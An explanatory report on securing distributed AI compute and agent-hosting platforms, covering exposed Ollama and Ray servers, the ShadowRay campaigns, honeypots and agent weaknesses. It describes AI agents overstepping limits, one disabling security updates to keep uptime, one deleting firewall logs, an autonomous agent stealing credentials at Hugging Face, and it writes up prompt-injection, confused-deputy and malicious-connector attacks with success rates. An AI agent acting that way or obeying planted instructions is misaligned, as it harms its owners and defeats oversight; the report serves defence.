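# Cybersecurity of distributed AI infrastructure and the platforms that run AI agents

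## What is AI infrastructure, and what has to be protected in it?

AI infrastructure is the hardware, networks, software and facilities that developers use to train and run AI models. Securing it is mostly ordinary computer security, which means protecting machines and data from theft, sabotage and accidents. The job has become harder because companies now spread the computing over many sites and operators, and because much of it runs agents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Agents read material that strangers wrote, hold credentials for other systems and act on those systems, often with nobody watching each step.

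The machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its outputs improve. Inference uses the finished model to compute a response to a question, a picture or a file. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and reads its data in big batches, while inference handles a stream of small requests from many people at once. An operator can close a training cluster to the public, but a public inference service has to accept requests from outside.

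### The machines and the software that runs them

The basic unit is the accelerator node, a server that carries several accelerators. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and another high-speed network joins the racks into a cluster, which software can treat as one large computer. The chipmaker NVIDIA designs its own clusters in blocks of 64 servers.

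*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone consists of the nodes. The storage zone keeps training data, saved copies of partly trained models and finished weights. The access zone faces the outside world, and its main component is a gateway that receives requests, routes them to the right servers, counts usage and filters some of the traffic. Administrators run everything from the management zone.

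Users of a cluster submit jobs to a scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, which finds free nodes and starts the work. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the software that schedules work, creates machines and grants access. It needs high privileges because it starts processes for every user, and an intruder who takes it over gains those privileges. According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), full administrator rights on one compute node may, depending on configuration, amount to full rights on all of them. Each server also has a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine or change its start-up settings remotely, whatever its operating system is doing. An intruder who gains access to that processor can operate at a level below most of the usual security software.

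This is why operators keep management traffic on a separate network. NVIDIA describes one network for traffic between nodes, another for storage and a third for management. It separates storage traffic for speed, but separate networks also limit what an intruder can reach from any one foothold.

Two more layers of software sit on top. The first is the model server, which loads the weights into the accelerators' memory and answers requests over the network, so a popular model exists in many working copies at once. Some of these servers run outside guarded data centres. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe model servers and agent tools installed by individuals and small teams with little security expertise, often where untrusted networks can reach them directly. The top layer is the agent-hosting platform, which supplies agents with a model, a place to run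 code, memory, tools and credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a service).

### One agent task, followed through the stack

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted agent to fix a fault in the login code of a web shop. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent may open the relevant files, run the shop's tests to locate the failure, change the code, and then alternate between testing and small corrections until everything passes. During this work, the task crosses several trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line in a system across which data or requests need checking because the other side deserves less trust.

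The request arrives at the gateway, the boundary between user and platform, which checks who the programmer is and whether the account covers this code. The control plane then creates a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code inside it can reach, and copies the shop's program into it. The edge of the sandbox is another boundary. The program may contain libraries that nobody at the shop has read, and the same physical machine may be running work for other tenants, the customers or workloads that share the hardware.

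*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next part, the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs. A controlling program called the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and the programmer's request, then sends it to the model server. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, in this case a command that runs the tests. This request is only a proposal in text. The harness turns it into an action, so the boundary between model and harness is a natural place to refuse a command.

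The command runs in the sandbox. The harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This sends data across a boundary in the other direction, a crossing with no close equivalent in older software. The test output, and any file or web page the agent opened, is now in the same stream of text as the programmer's instructions. If someone has planted a sentence there that reads like an order, the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. The planted sentence stays in the prompt for later steps until the harness trims or summarises the history.

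Once the tests pass, the agent needs a credential to send the repaired code back to the shop's repository, and where the platform keeps that credential matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design that ran everything in one container, with the credentials beside whatever code the model had written. The later design runs the harness outside the sandbox and keeps the credentials away from the agent. For the repository, the platform uses the access token while it sets up the sandbox, so the agent can send code without handling the token. For other services, a proxy takes the agent's request, fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the call itself. The boundary between the sandbox and the vault is probably the most important one in the chain. There is another between the platform and the outside service, which receives only a valid token that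 doesn't show whether the programmer, the agent or a thief is using it.

These boundaries do not always cover what a user would expect. Bolin notes that the sandbox in the OpenAI agent covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

The attack surface is every point where an attacker can send input to a system or try to enter it. For the web shop, this includes the gateway, the model server, the scheduler, every file in the repository and every page the agent might open. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its current task needs, such as a token that can write to this one repository and expires tonight, rather than one that opens all the company's code for a year. Anthropic's engineers consider narrow tokens an obvious but insufficient measure, because deciding what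 to allow means guessing what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving.

In lateral movement, an intruder goes from the first compromised machine to others. A thief who finds a broad token in the sandbox might use it to enter the shop's build server, find a second key there, and go on to the customer database. A similar attack happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous agent system got in, took cloud credentials and moved across several internal clusters, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The action log that Hugging Face analysed for its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) held more than 17,000 events.

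### What an attacker could take or break

Most lists of what to protect in AI infrastructure start with model weights. These files are the product of the developer's spending on data, research and computing, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2024 that a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model, because the developer could no longer monitor its use or refuse service. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. Attackers can also corrupt a model by tampering with its training data or stored weights, so that it performs worse or misbehaves on inputs they have chosen.

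The know-how used to produce the weights also needs protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method could therefore save a rival years. Methods are also harder to guard than a file, because they are spread across documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal them.

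User data includes what people type, the files they upload and whatever an agent collects while it works. A leak exposes personal information and trade secrets, and may bring penalties under privacy law. Data can also leak through shared hardware. If an operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next tenant may be able to read what the previous one left there. Falsified user data can also cause harm, such as when an agent pays an invoice because a record was altered.

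The damage from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. Yang and colleagues point out that leaked keys for AI services cause direct financial loss and help an attacker map a company's internal systems. The owner also finds out late, because actions taken under a genuine identity look legitimate in the logs.

Computing time is itself valuable to attackers. An attacker who finds a model server that doesn't require a login can run their own jobs on its accelerators at the owner's expense and delay legitimate ones.

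The integrity of outputs is easy to overlook because tampering with them doesn't remove anything. In the web shop, the worst result might be a repair that passes every test but lets a stranger log in. Operators also have to distinguish tampering from hardware faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe "silent data corruption", in which a defective chip returns a wrong sum without any warning. A strange result is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

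Availability means that the service runs when people need it. Large clusters are fragile even without attacks. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed node can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. An attacker can also disrupt the service by sending requests designed to consume a lot of computation, or by targeting power and cooling.

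The owners of these assets do not fully trust one another. Tenants want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights safe from sabotage, and the operator of the building has to guard against hostile code from tenants. A measure that satisfies one party can leave the others exposed. For example, encrypting a disk with keys that the operator holds protects a tenant's data from burglars, but the operator can still read it.

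### Who attacks

Some attackers steal computing time by finding unprotected servers and running their own jobs on them. Extortion groups lock or copy data and demand payment. Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have access that outsiders must gain, and may do harm deliberately or by mistake. States want model weights and research secrets, and some may want the means to sabotage a rival's systems. AI agents are the newest threat. An agent may act for an attacker or outside its instructions, which is why Guo and Tomlinson class agents as "insiders".

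Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation, using a scale from RAND's earlier work on model weights.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates and industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
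| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The scale helps an operator decide whom to defend against, since measures that stop a hobbyist may not delay an intelligence agency for long. It can also mislead, because the experts the RAND team consulted judged that even the lowest tier could feasibly reach research secrets by several routes, including exposed credentials, faulty configuration and social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access, money or information). These routes rely on the defender's mistakes and require little skill from the attacker.

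### Keeping attackers out, and keeping the agent within limits

Most of the measures described so far keep intruders out. An agent raises a separate problem, because the operator has already given it access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Keeping intruders out would not prevent this, because the agent is who it claims to be and its credential is valid.

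Limiting single actions is also not enough to prevent harm. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that an agent can cause harm by combining actions that it had permission to take individually. For example, the web shop's agent is allowed to read the customer list to reproduce the fault, and to post a question about an error message on a public forum. If it pastes lines from the customer list into its question, it leaks customer data.

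A platform needs both kinds of protection because a failure of either can undo the other. The agent that switched off updates has opened the system to outsiders, and an outsider who plants text in a file may take over an agent that would otherwise have behaved. The two cases can look identical to the operator, who sees a valid token being used for something nobody wanted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, therefore treats the agent as an untrusted tenant, with controls meant to hold even if an attacker has taken it over completely. With this approach, the operator does not have to work out why an agent is misbehaving before the limits apply.

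An agent needs access to be useful. The web shop's agent must be able to change the login code, but a bad change to that code is what the shop fears. A person can review the change before it goes live, though this takes up some of the time the agent saved. The five governments' agencies are more cautious and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would probably rule out repairing the login code of a working shop.

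## Why does spreading AI compute over many sites and operators create more ways in?

Repairing the web shop's login code might involve a gateway in one city, a model server in another and a sandbox that the platform rents from a different company. Each place has its own administrators, network links and stored credentials, and an intruder can begin an attack by breaking into any one of these places. Operators spread their computing in several ways, and each way adds different weaknesses.

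### Four ways of spreading the work

The most tightly coupled arrangement runs one job on many machines. Inside the cluster, this adds constant traffic over the links between nodes and a scheduler with privileges on every machine. The cluster may still have only one entrance, but an attacker who gets through it can usually reach everything the job can reach.

A company may also spread its work over many data centres, which requires long-distance links, staff and contractors in each building, and remote management interfaces. Each site that serves a model needs a copy of the weights, along with keys that identify it to the other sites. A single owner can at least impose the same security policy everywhere, but credentials that several sites accept are dangerous because a thief can use them to move between sites, much as the intruder at Hugging Face moved between clusters.

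Each cloud provider that a renter adds brings its own employees, login system and management console, and may place other customers on the same hardware. The renter holds a key for every provider and often stores the keys together. For example, developers use the gateway program LiteLLM to reach many model providers through a single interface. The internet-scanning company Censys (2026) warns that a break-in at one LiteLLM server exposes the keys for every provider it connects to. Attackers were already exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that requires no login, and the number of installations visible from the internet had nearly doubled in nine months.

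In the loosest arrangement, models run on edge devices, such as phones and factory equipment, and on servers that people run for themselves. This adds owners, many of whom have no security staff. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, mapped publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models on one's own machine. Depending on the classification, between a third and over half of them were on telecom networks, which include home broadband. Nearly a fifth were on networks of unknown type, so a defender who spots a hijacked machine may not know whom to notify. Most of these servers run models whose weights anyone can download, so intruders are after the computing time, users' prompts and any stored credentials. A company that puts a private model on its customers' devices also risks theft of the weights, and one that trains on volunteers' machines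 risks that some operators are themselves hostile.

### Software that expects a trusted network

Much of the software for these arrangements assumes that anyone who can reach it over the network is allowed to use it, so the operator has to keep unauthorized users out, usually with a firewall. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, argue that the large number of open AI servers is a predictable result of this design, not just of carelessness.

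Ray, an open-source framework that distributes Python programs over a cluster, accepts jobs through a web interface that requires no login by design. A job is code, so anyone who can reach the interface can run code on the cluster. Ollama also has no login of its own, but it is safer by default because a fresh installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To share it with colleagues, the operator changes one setting so that it listens on the network. It then accepts requests from anyone who can reach it, unless something in front of it restricts access.

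Researchers reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022) in 2023. The vendor disputed the report, and MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* records its position that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. That position is partly reasonable, because Ray exists to run whatever code it receives, and a firewall around the whole cluster protects more than a password on one interface would. But because the flaw was disputed, it did not get an ordinary fix, so operators had no repaired version to install and tools that search for outdated software had nothing to flag. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, was still marked "disputed" in August 2026, although operators of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose to require a login token.

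Ordinary security tools miss much of this software for other reasons too. Yang and colleagues point out that many AI components are too new to be in the catalogues that scanners use to recognise programs. Their irregular version numbers also interfere with automatic checks for whether an update is due.

### How many servers are exposed

In the broadest measurement, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for the characteristic ports and page titles of 15 frameworks. As of 20 April 2025, they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services, including 155,423 running Ollama. More than 40% of the 320,102 services used unencrypted connections.

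They then took a random sample from each framework and sent requests without logging in. Ollama responded in 309 of 384 cases, or 80%. Open WebUI, a chat page often used as a front end for Ollama, responded in 2 of 381. The model server vLLM responded in 10 of 362, and Jupyter, a programming notebook that can run code, in 53 of 379. Multiplying each framework's rate by its total gives roughly 133,000 services that would respond without a login, about 94% of them Ollama. By that estimate, well over half of the exposed services would refuse the request or give no useful reply.

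About 75% of the Ollama servers responded to a request for their list of models, 57% to a request to generate text and 28% to a request to delete a model.

Counts like these also depend on what is counted. Hou and colleagues counted services, and one machine can offer many. At one web domain, they found 6,206 services on two internet addresses.

Later surveys each measured something slightly different. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues found nearly 230,000 servers that hosted Ollama at some point between September and mid-December 2025, but only about 113,000 answered basic queries as Ollama should. SentinelLABS recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. In 2026, Censys counted more than 294,000 addresses across 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in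 October 2025. Censys presumably used the same method throughout, so this rise of about 60% is better evidence of growth than any comparison between different teams' totals.

Some of the machines appear to be honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to study whoever contacts them. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reported that more than half of the hosts with an open Ollama server were in one Amazon network. Many of these offered an implausible mix of unrelated services, which made Censys suspect they were honeypots.

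The genuine servers are often badly out of date. Girnus and colleagues found that the age of exposed Ollama servers closely matched the age of the software on them, which suggests that most owners install the program once and never update it. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that lets a stranger read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including keys and other users' conversations. The developers released a fix in February 2026, before the flaw was publicly disclosed in May, but it protects only owners who install it.

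### What arrives at an exposed server

Hammouchi and Lenzini built their own honeypot, InferD, to see who comes calling. It imitates 14 services. Nine pose as self-hosted programs with open ports, such as Ollama and Jupyter, and five pose as commercial model services that a visitor needs a key to use. (A scanner that came across InferD could therefore record nine exposed AI programs on a machine with no model on it.)

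The decoy, InferD, answers visitors with prepared replies, records what they are trying to do and runs nothing. A real model behind it would have given attackers something to abuse, and the model's cost and changing answers would have made the results harder to analyse. The operating system also blocks InferD from opening outside connections, so a bug could not turn it into a base for attacks on other people.

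The pair ran InferD on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although the pair had not advertised the server. It logged 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most visitors were cataloguing what the server offered: 71% of the addresses sent only one request, and nearly two thirds of all requests were only for the front page or the list of models.

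One group used three addresses to send 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway, each carrying a program designed to collect credentials. The program searched for about 80 named secrets belonging to model providers, cloud companies and other services, which fits the observation that renters keep their keys together in a gateway. A second version appeared three days after the first and could collect from more cloud systems. The program was designed to send any credentials it found back inside the gateway's normal reply, so an operator who watches only for unusual outgoing connections would not notice the theft.

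These are early results from a single location, and Hammouchi and Lenzini make no claim about how common such attacks are. InferD recorded no use of its planted keys, but Hammouchi and Lenzini had not yet put them anywhere that thieves look. A skilled visitor could identify the decoy by asking a question that requires reasoning. Other honeypots have recorded more traffic. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company GreyNoise logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, most of them apparently reconnaissance.

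### ShadowRay 2.0

Attackers exploited the missing login in Ray in what researchers described as the first known attacks on AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. This campaign, called ShadowRay, ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and hit education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations, among others. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a larger campaign, which they found in early November 2025, though traces suggest it may have begun in September 2024. Theirs is the main first-hand account, and they work for Oligo Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack.

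The attackers, who used the name IronErn440, searched the internet for Ray interfaces that would accept a job from anyone. Once they controlled one machine in a cluster, they did not have to break into the rest, because Ray distributes work to every node. They installed software that mined cryptocurrency and disguised it as routine system activity. They also used the captured clusters to find more victims, so the campaign spread partly by itself. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the style of the code and its comments that a language model had written much of it.

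The attackers stored their programs on GitLab, a public code-hosting service, and infected machines kept fetching new versions from there. Taking down this central repository delayed the attackers by a few days at most. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a rival service. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but the attackers opened another account within two hours. The campaign was still running when Lumelsky and Elbaz published their findings on 18 November.

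One captured cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Rival gangs competed for these machines, shutting down each other's mining software and sometimes the owner's legitimate work. The attackers also took database passwords and used some clusters to flood other websites with traffic. On one server, they could access 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the intruders could have copied proprietary models, but not that they did.

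Other criminals took up the same flaw. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, counted 803 attempts to exploit it in the last quarter of 2025, only 45 of them in October. Three established botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one controller, had added an exploit for it to their automated tools. These figures come from one security vendor's sensors and count attempts, so they show rising interest but not how many new victims there were.

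### Why the counts of Ray servers disagree

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* reports more than 5,000. The two figures probably describe different things.

The higher figure comes from Shodan, another search engine for connected machines, and is best read as a count of addresses that looked like Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some were honeypots and that they had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Their figures for growth are also inconsistent. They recall "a few thousand" exposed servers at the time of the first campaign, which would mean perhaps a hundredfold increase, but the caption to their map gives a tenfold one.

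The lower figure is less well sourced. Daily Security Review names no scan behind it and applies it both to nodes that strangers can reach and to nodes the attackers have infected. It also reports that an old Ray update fixed the vulnerability, which contradicts Lumelsky and Elbaz. Still, narrower counts tend to be small. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) found 315 affected hosts in March 2024. Thousands of real Ray clusters may well be open to strangers, but that is a guess from thin evidence, and neither headline figure is a reliable count of victims.

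An exposed server may not be vulnerable, because it may have a login page in front of it, run a patched version or be a decoy. A server can also be vulnerable without being exposed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a separate flaw in Ray that a malicious website can exploit when a developer running Ray visits it. The developer's browser is already inside the trusted network, so a firewall around that network doesn't help. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198* puts the number of vulnerable installations at about 2,100 but doesn't give a counting method.

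Attackers have used this second flaw. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to install the fixed version or stop using Ray. This weakens the case for leaving security to the surrounding network, because the attack came through someone who was allowed on that network.

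### Sharing an accelerator with strangers

Renting also exposes a tenant to other tenants of the same machine. Providers commonly separate tenants with containers, which package a program with its own files but still use the host machine's operating system. Work for the GPU then passes through the host's driver. Depending on how the provider divides the machine, tenants may share that driver, the tools that connect containers to the GPU, and the GPU itself, including its memory. They also depend on the same management processor, and an intruder who took it over might still have access when the next tenant arrived.

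Drivers are a common source of flaws. Girnus and colleagues identified 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities published between 2018 and 2025, of which 3,127 concerned GPUs and other AI hardware. This category includes drivers, programming libraries, software that splits a GPU among virtual machines, and NVIDIA's ready-made AI servers. Most of the vulnerabilities in it are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it should use. These errors can let an ordinary user gain administrator rights or let code escape from its container. Disclosures in this category rose by 21.6% in 2025.

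Model servers can also leak data between tenants. vLLM caches partly processed prompts to save work. Hou and colleagues cite research showing that one user of such a shared cache can reconstruct another's prompts from how the cache behaves.

These totals partly reflect how much effort people put into finding flaws. Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack popular products for prizes, added a category for AI infrastructure in 2025, and an earlier jump in the figures came from one company's audit of its own framework. Girnus and colleagues found that 18% of the hardware flaws were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of those in language-model tools.

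Attackers don't necessarily use every disclosed flaw. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities includes the browser flaw in Ray, the one in LiteLLM and, by Censys's count, four in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. All of these are in software that operators install on top of the hardware. The ShadowRay attackers didn't need a driver flaw, because they got in through the job interface. A flaw that breaks the separation between tenants is most useful to someone who has already rented space beside a chosen victim, which takes more planning than scanning for open ports. That would make such attacks rarer, and probably harder to notice.

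### What fifty sites do to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. If the sites are independent, the chance that all *n* of them get through the year safely is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The owner's loss then depends on how far an intruder can move beyond the first site breached.

| Sites | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches a year | Chance of losing everything if sites are fully separate | Chance of losing everything if one breach opens all sites |
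|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 | Almost nil | 18% |
| 50 | 64% | 1 | Almost nil | 64% |

The 64% figure does not distinguish small breaches from disastrous ones. If an owner divides customer records equally among fifty separate sites, each breach exposes one fiftieth of them. With an average of one breach a year, the expected annual loss is 2% of the records, the same as if they were all kept at one site. The owner has traded a small risk of losing everything for frequent smaller losses. This is a good trade for a business that could survive a leak of 2% of its records but not of all of them.

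Model weights can't be divided in this way, because a site that serves a model normally needs all of them. A breach that reaches the weights at any one of the fifty sites therefore exposes the complete model, and each additional site increases the risk of theft. More sites can improve availability, however. If one of ten sites has to shut down after an attack, the other nine can keep the service running, provided they have spare capacity. Whether fifty sites are a sensible choice can therefore depend on whether a company is more worried about interruptions or theft.

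Sites differ in how secure they are, and the weakest has a disproportionate effect on the overall risk. If ten sites each have a 2% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 18%. If one of them is neglected and its chance rises to 20%, the overall chance rises to 33%.

Real sites are also not independent. They often run the same software, so a newly discovered flaw affects all of them on the same day. In the extreme case, where trouble at one site always means trouble at every site, fifty sites have the same 2% chance of trouble as one, but all fifty are affected. SentinelLABS saw this danger in the Ollama servers. They are scattered over 130 countries, so no authority could switch them off, yet 48% of them use the same compressed format for their models. One flaw in how they handle that format could affect a large share of them at once.

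Distribution limits the damage from a break-in when the sites are truly separate. Each site needs its own keys, which don't work at the others, and should store only the data its users need. Its administrators should have no rights elsewhere. If all the sites accept logins from one identity system, or are run by one control plane that can start work anywhere, an attacker who gets into any site can reach the others. Distribution then increases the damage, and the right-hand column of the table applies. An operator can test its separation by working out what an attacker with one site's administrator account could do at the others.

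But separation slows maintenance. Hou and colleagues observe that centralised platforms can install fixes and enforce rules efficiently, while practices across scattered servers are inconsistent. An operator with fifty independent control planes must apply an urgent fix fifty times, and CISA allowed three days for the fix in Ray. A possible compromise is a central service that publishes approved updates but cannot log in to any site or start jobs there. Local administrators would install the updates. Fixes would still spread quickly, but so would a malicious update if someone took over the service.

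## What new weaknesses do platforms that host AI agents have?

Most of the exposed servers described so far were open because their software had no login or the owner had not set one up. But outsiders can misuse an agent even when every login works, because the agent receives its instructions and data in one stream of text. The web shop's agent, for example, received its test output this way. The harness can label the data, but the labels are also text. Models are trained to take these labels into account, but training does not guarantee that they will.

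Web programmers had a similar problem when their programs built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers solved this problem, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with computer memory, where the operating system can mark an area as data and refuse to run anything stored there. According to the paper, current models cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions, and no solution has been widely adopted.

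### Prompt injection and the limits of filtering

In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the agent types the unwanted instruction. For example, a customer might tell the shop's order-tracking assistant to forget about parcels and write a poem about penguins. In indirect prompt injection, the agent finds the instruction in something it reads while it works. Someone might leave a comment in one of the shop's files telling any assistant that opens it to end its report with a penguin poem. The injection has worked if the programmer who asked for a login repair also gets a poem. The comment's author may never have had an account on the platform.

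A filter that removes planted instructions before the model reads them has to judge where each instruction came from and whether it serves the task, which the model itself fails to do reliably. The wording alone doesn't settle this. "Delete the old login file" is a proper request from the programmer, a reasonable suggestion in a colleague's bug report and an attack in a library that a stranger wrote. Attackers can also reword an instruction as often as they like. Chu notes that filters catch text that looks odd but miss text that reads naturally, and that defences that check only what users type don't check what arrives later through tools.

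Chu's survey traces every attack on agents' tools to the fact that tool output enters the prompt with nothing to mark it as low priority. An agent should give the most weight to its developer's instructions, then to the operator's, then to the user's, and the least to anything from the outside environment, including tool output.

### How often attacks succeed

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source personal agents. The best known, OpenClaw, can run commands on its owner's computer and use the owner's email and other accounts. The team wrote 16 attacks, delivered either through a malicious skill (an add-on that lets an agent do a new task) or through messages from someone with permission to chat with the agent. They restored a clean copy of the machine before each test, and a monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attack reached its goal. They tried each attack up to three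 times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded, of 16 | Attacks that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, easy to set up | 16 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten with security as the main aim | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small program | 7 | 1 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents: reading another user's data, and sending messages to people the agent had no reason to contact. IronClaw's score overstates its security, since four attacks did not apply to it, partly because it has fewer features. Of the remaining 12, 7 succeeded, compared with 7 of 15 against Nanobot. Nanobot blocked all five attacks on the host machine, but only because the team had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default.

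These scores measure the programs around the model more than the model's own resistance to injection, because the team chose attacks that did not depend on that resistance. They ran the attacks with one open-weight model, Qwen3.5. When they repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, though some needed rewording. With GPT-5.5, the attack on other users' data did not succeed within the team's budget.

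Extra tries raise an attacker's chance of success in the same way as extra sites. Three independent tries with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance of at least one success, and an injection with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. A low success rate therefore protects a platform only if something limits the number of tries, and attackers who can practise on their own accounts face no such limit.

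Having the model think more doesn't reliably protect an agent from attack. In one experiment Chu reports, researchers altered fewer than 5% of a web page's pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, and misled browsing agents 67% of the time. In some set-ups, letting the agent reflect on its work or explore more options made the attack more successful. Chu doesn't say how many tries the 67% rate is based on, so it isn't directly comparable with the three-try results above.

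### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies give the example of a company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions.

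An attacker can take over a minor tool that an AI agent uses. The tool has few rights of its own, but the agent reads its output, so the attacker can use carefully worded requests there to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off because the agent has permission to do these things, and the logs show a trusted identity. The finance system checks that the request comes from the agent, but not on whose behalf the agent is acting.

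The agencies also describe a simpler case, in which an employee outside the IT department asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, and so deletes the record of who has been trying to enter the network.

Confused deputies existed long before language models. The older ones typically perform a fixed set of operations, so a programmer can list the operations and add a check to each. An agent accepts any request expressed in words and chooses the operations itself, so listing every way to misuse it would be very hard.

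### Connectors, skills and credentials

Many agents find and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under this standard, a connector program called an MCP server gives the agent each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the form of input it accepts. The agent's model reads the descriptions to pick a tool. Yang and colleagues point out that the model treats these descriptions as trusted text, so whoever writes one can steer the agent. They know of no equivalent in traditional software, where a program's documentation can't make another program do anything.

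A tool's description can mislead an agent even without hidden instructions. According to the Australian agency and its partners, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and attackers publish tools whose names resemble those of genuine ones. A connector can also do its job while doing something harmful. Chu lists a real incident in which a connector for the email service Postmark sent blind copies of messages to an outsider.

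MCP servers also have the same kinds of flaws as other software. In the vulnerability data collected by Girnus and colleagues, more than 60% of MCP flaws involved injection, where input that should be treated as data runs as a command.

Another weakness comes from skills, which are mostly written directions for reaching a goal, sometimes packaged with programs. Pirch and colleagues report marketplaces that offer more than a million of them. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. A reviewer who reads a skill can't be sure what it will do, because the model chooses which tools to use at run time. The same directions can lead to different actions with another model, another task or other text in the prompt.

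All these components need credentials, and platforms often handle them carelessly. The Australian agency and its partners say that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them badly. Sharing a key also makes a theft harder to investigate and contain, because the logs don't show which agent used the key and cancelling it stops every agent that depends on it.

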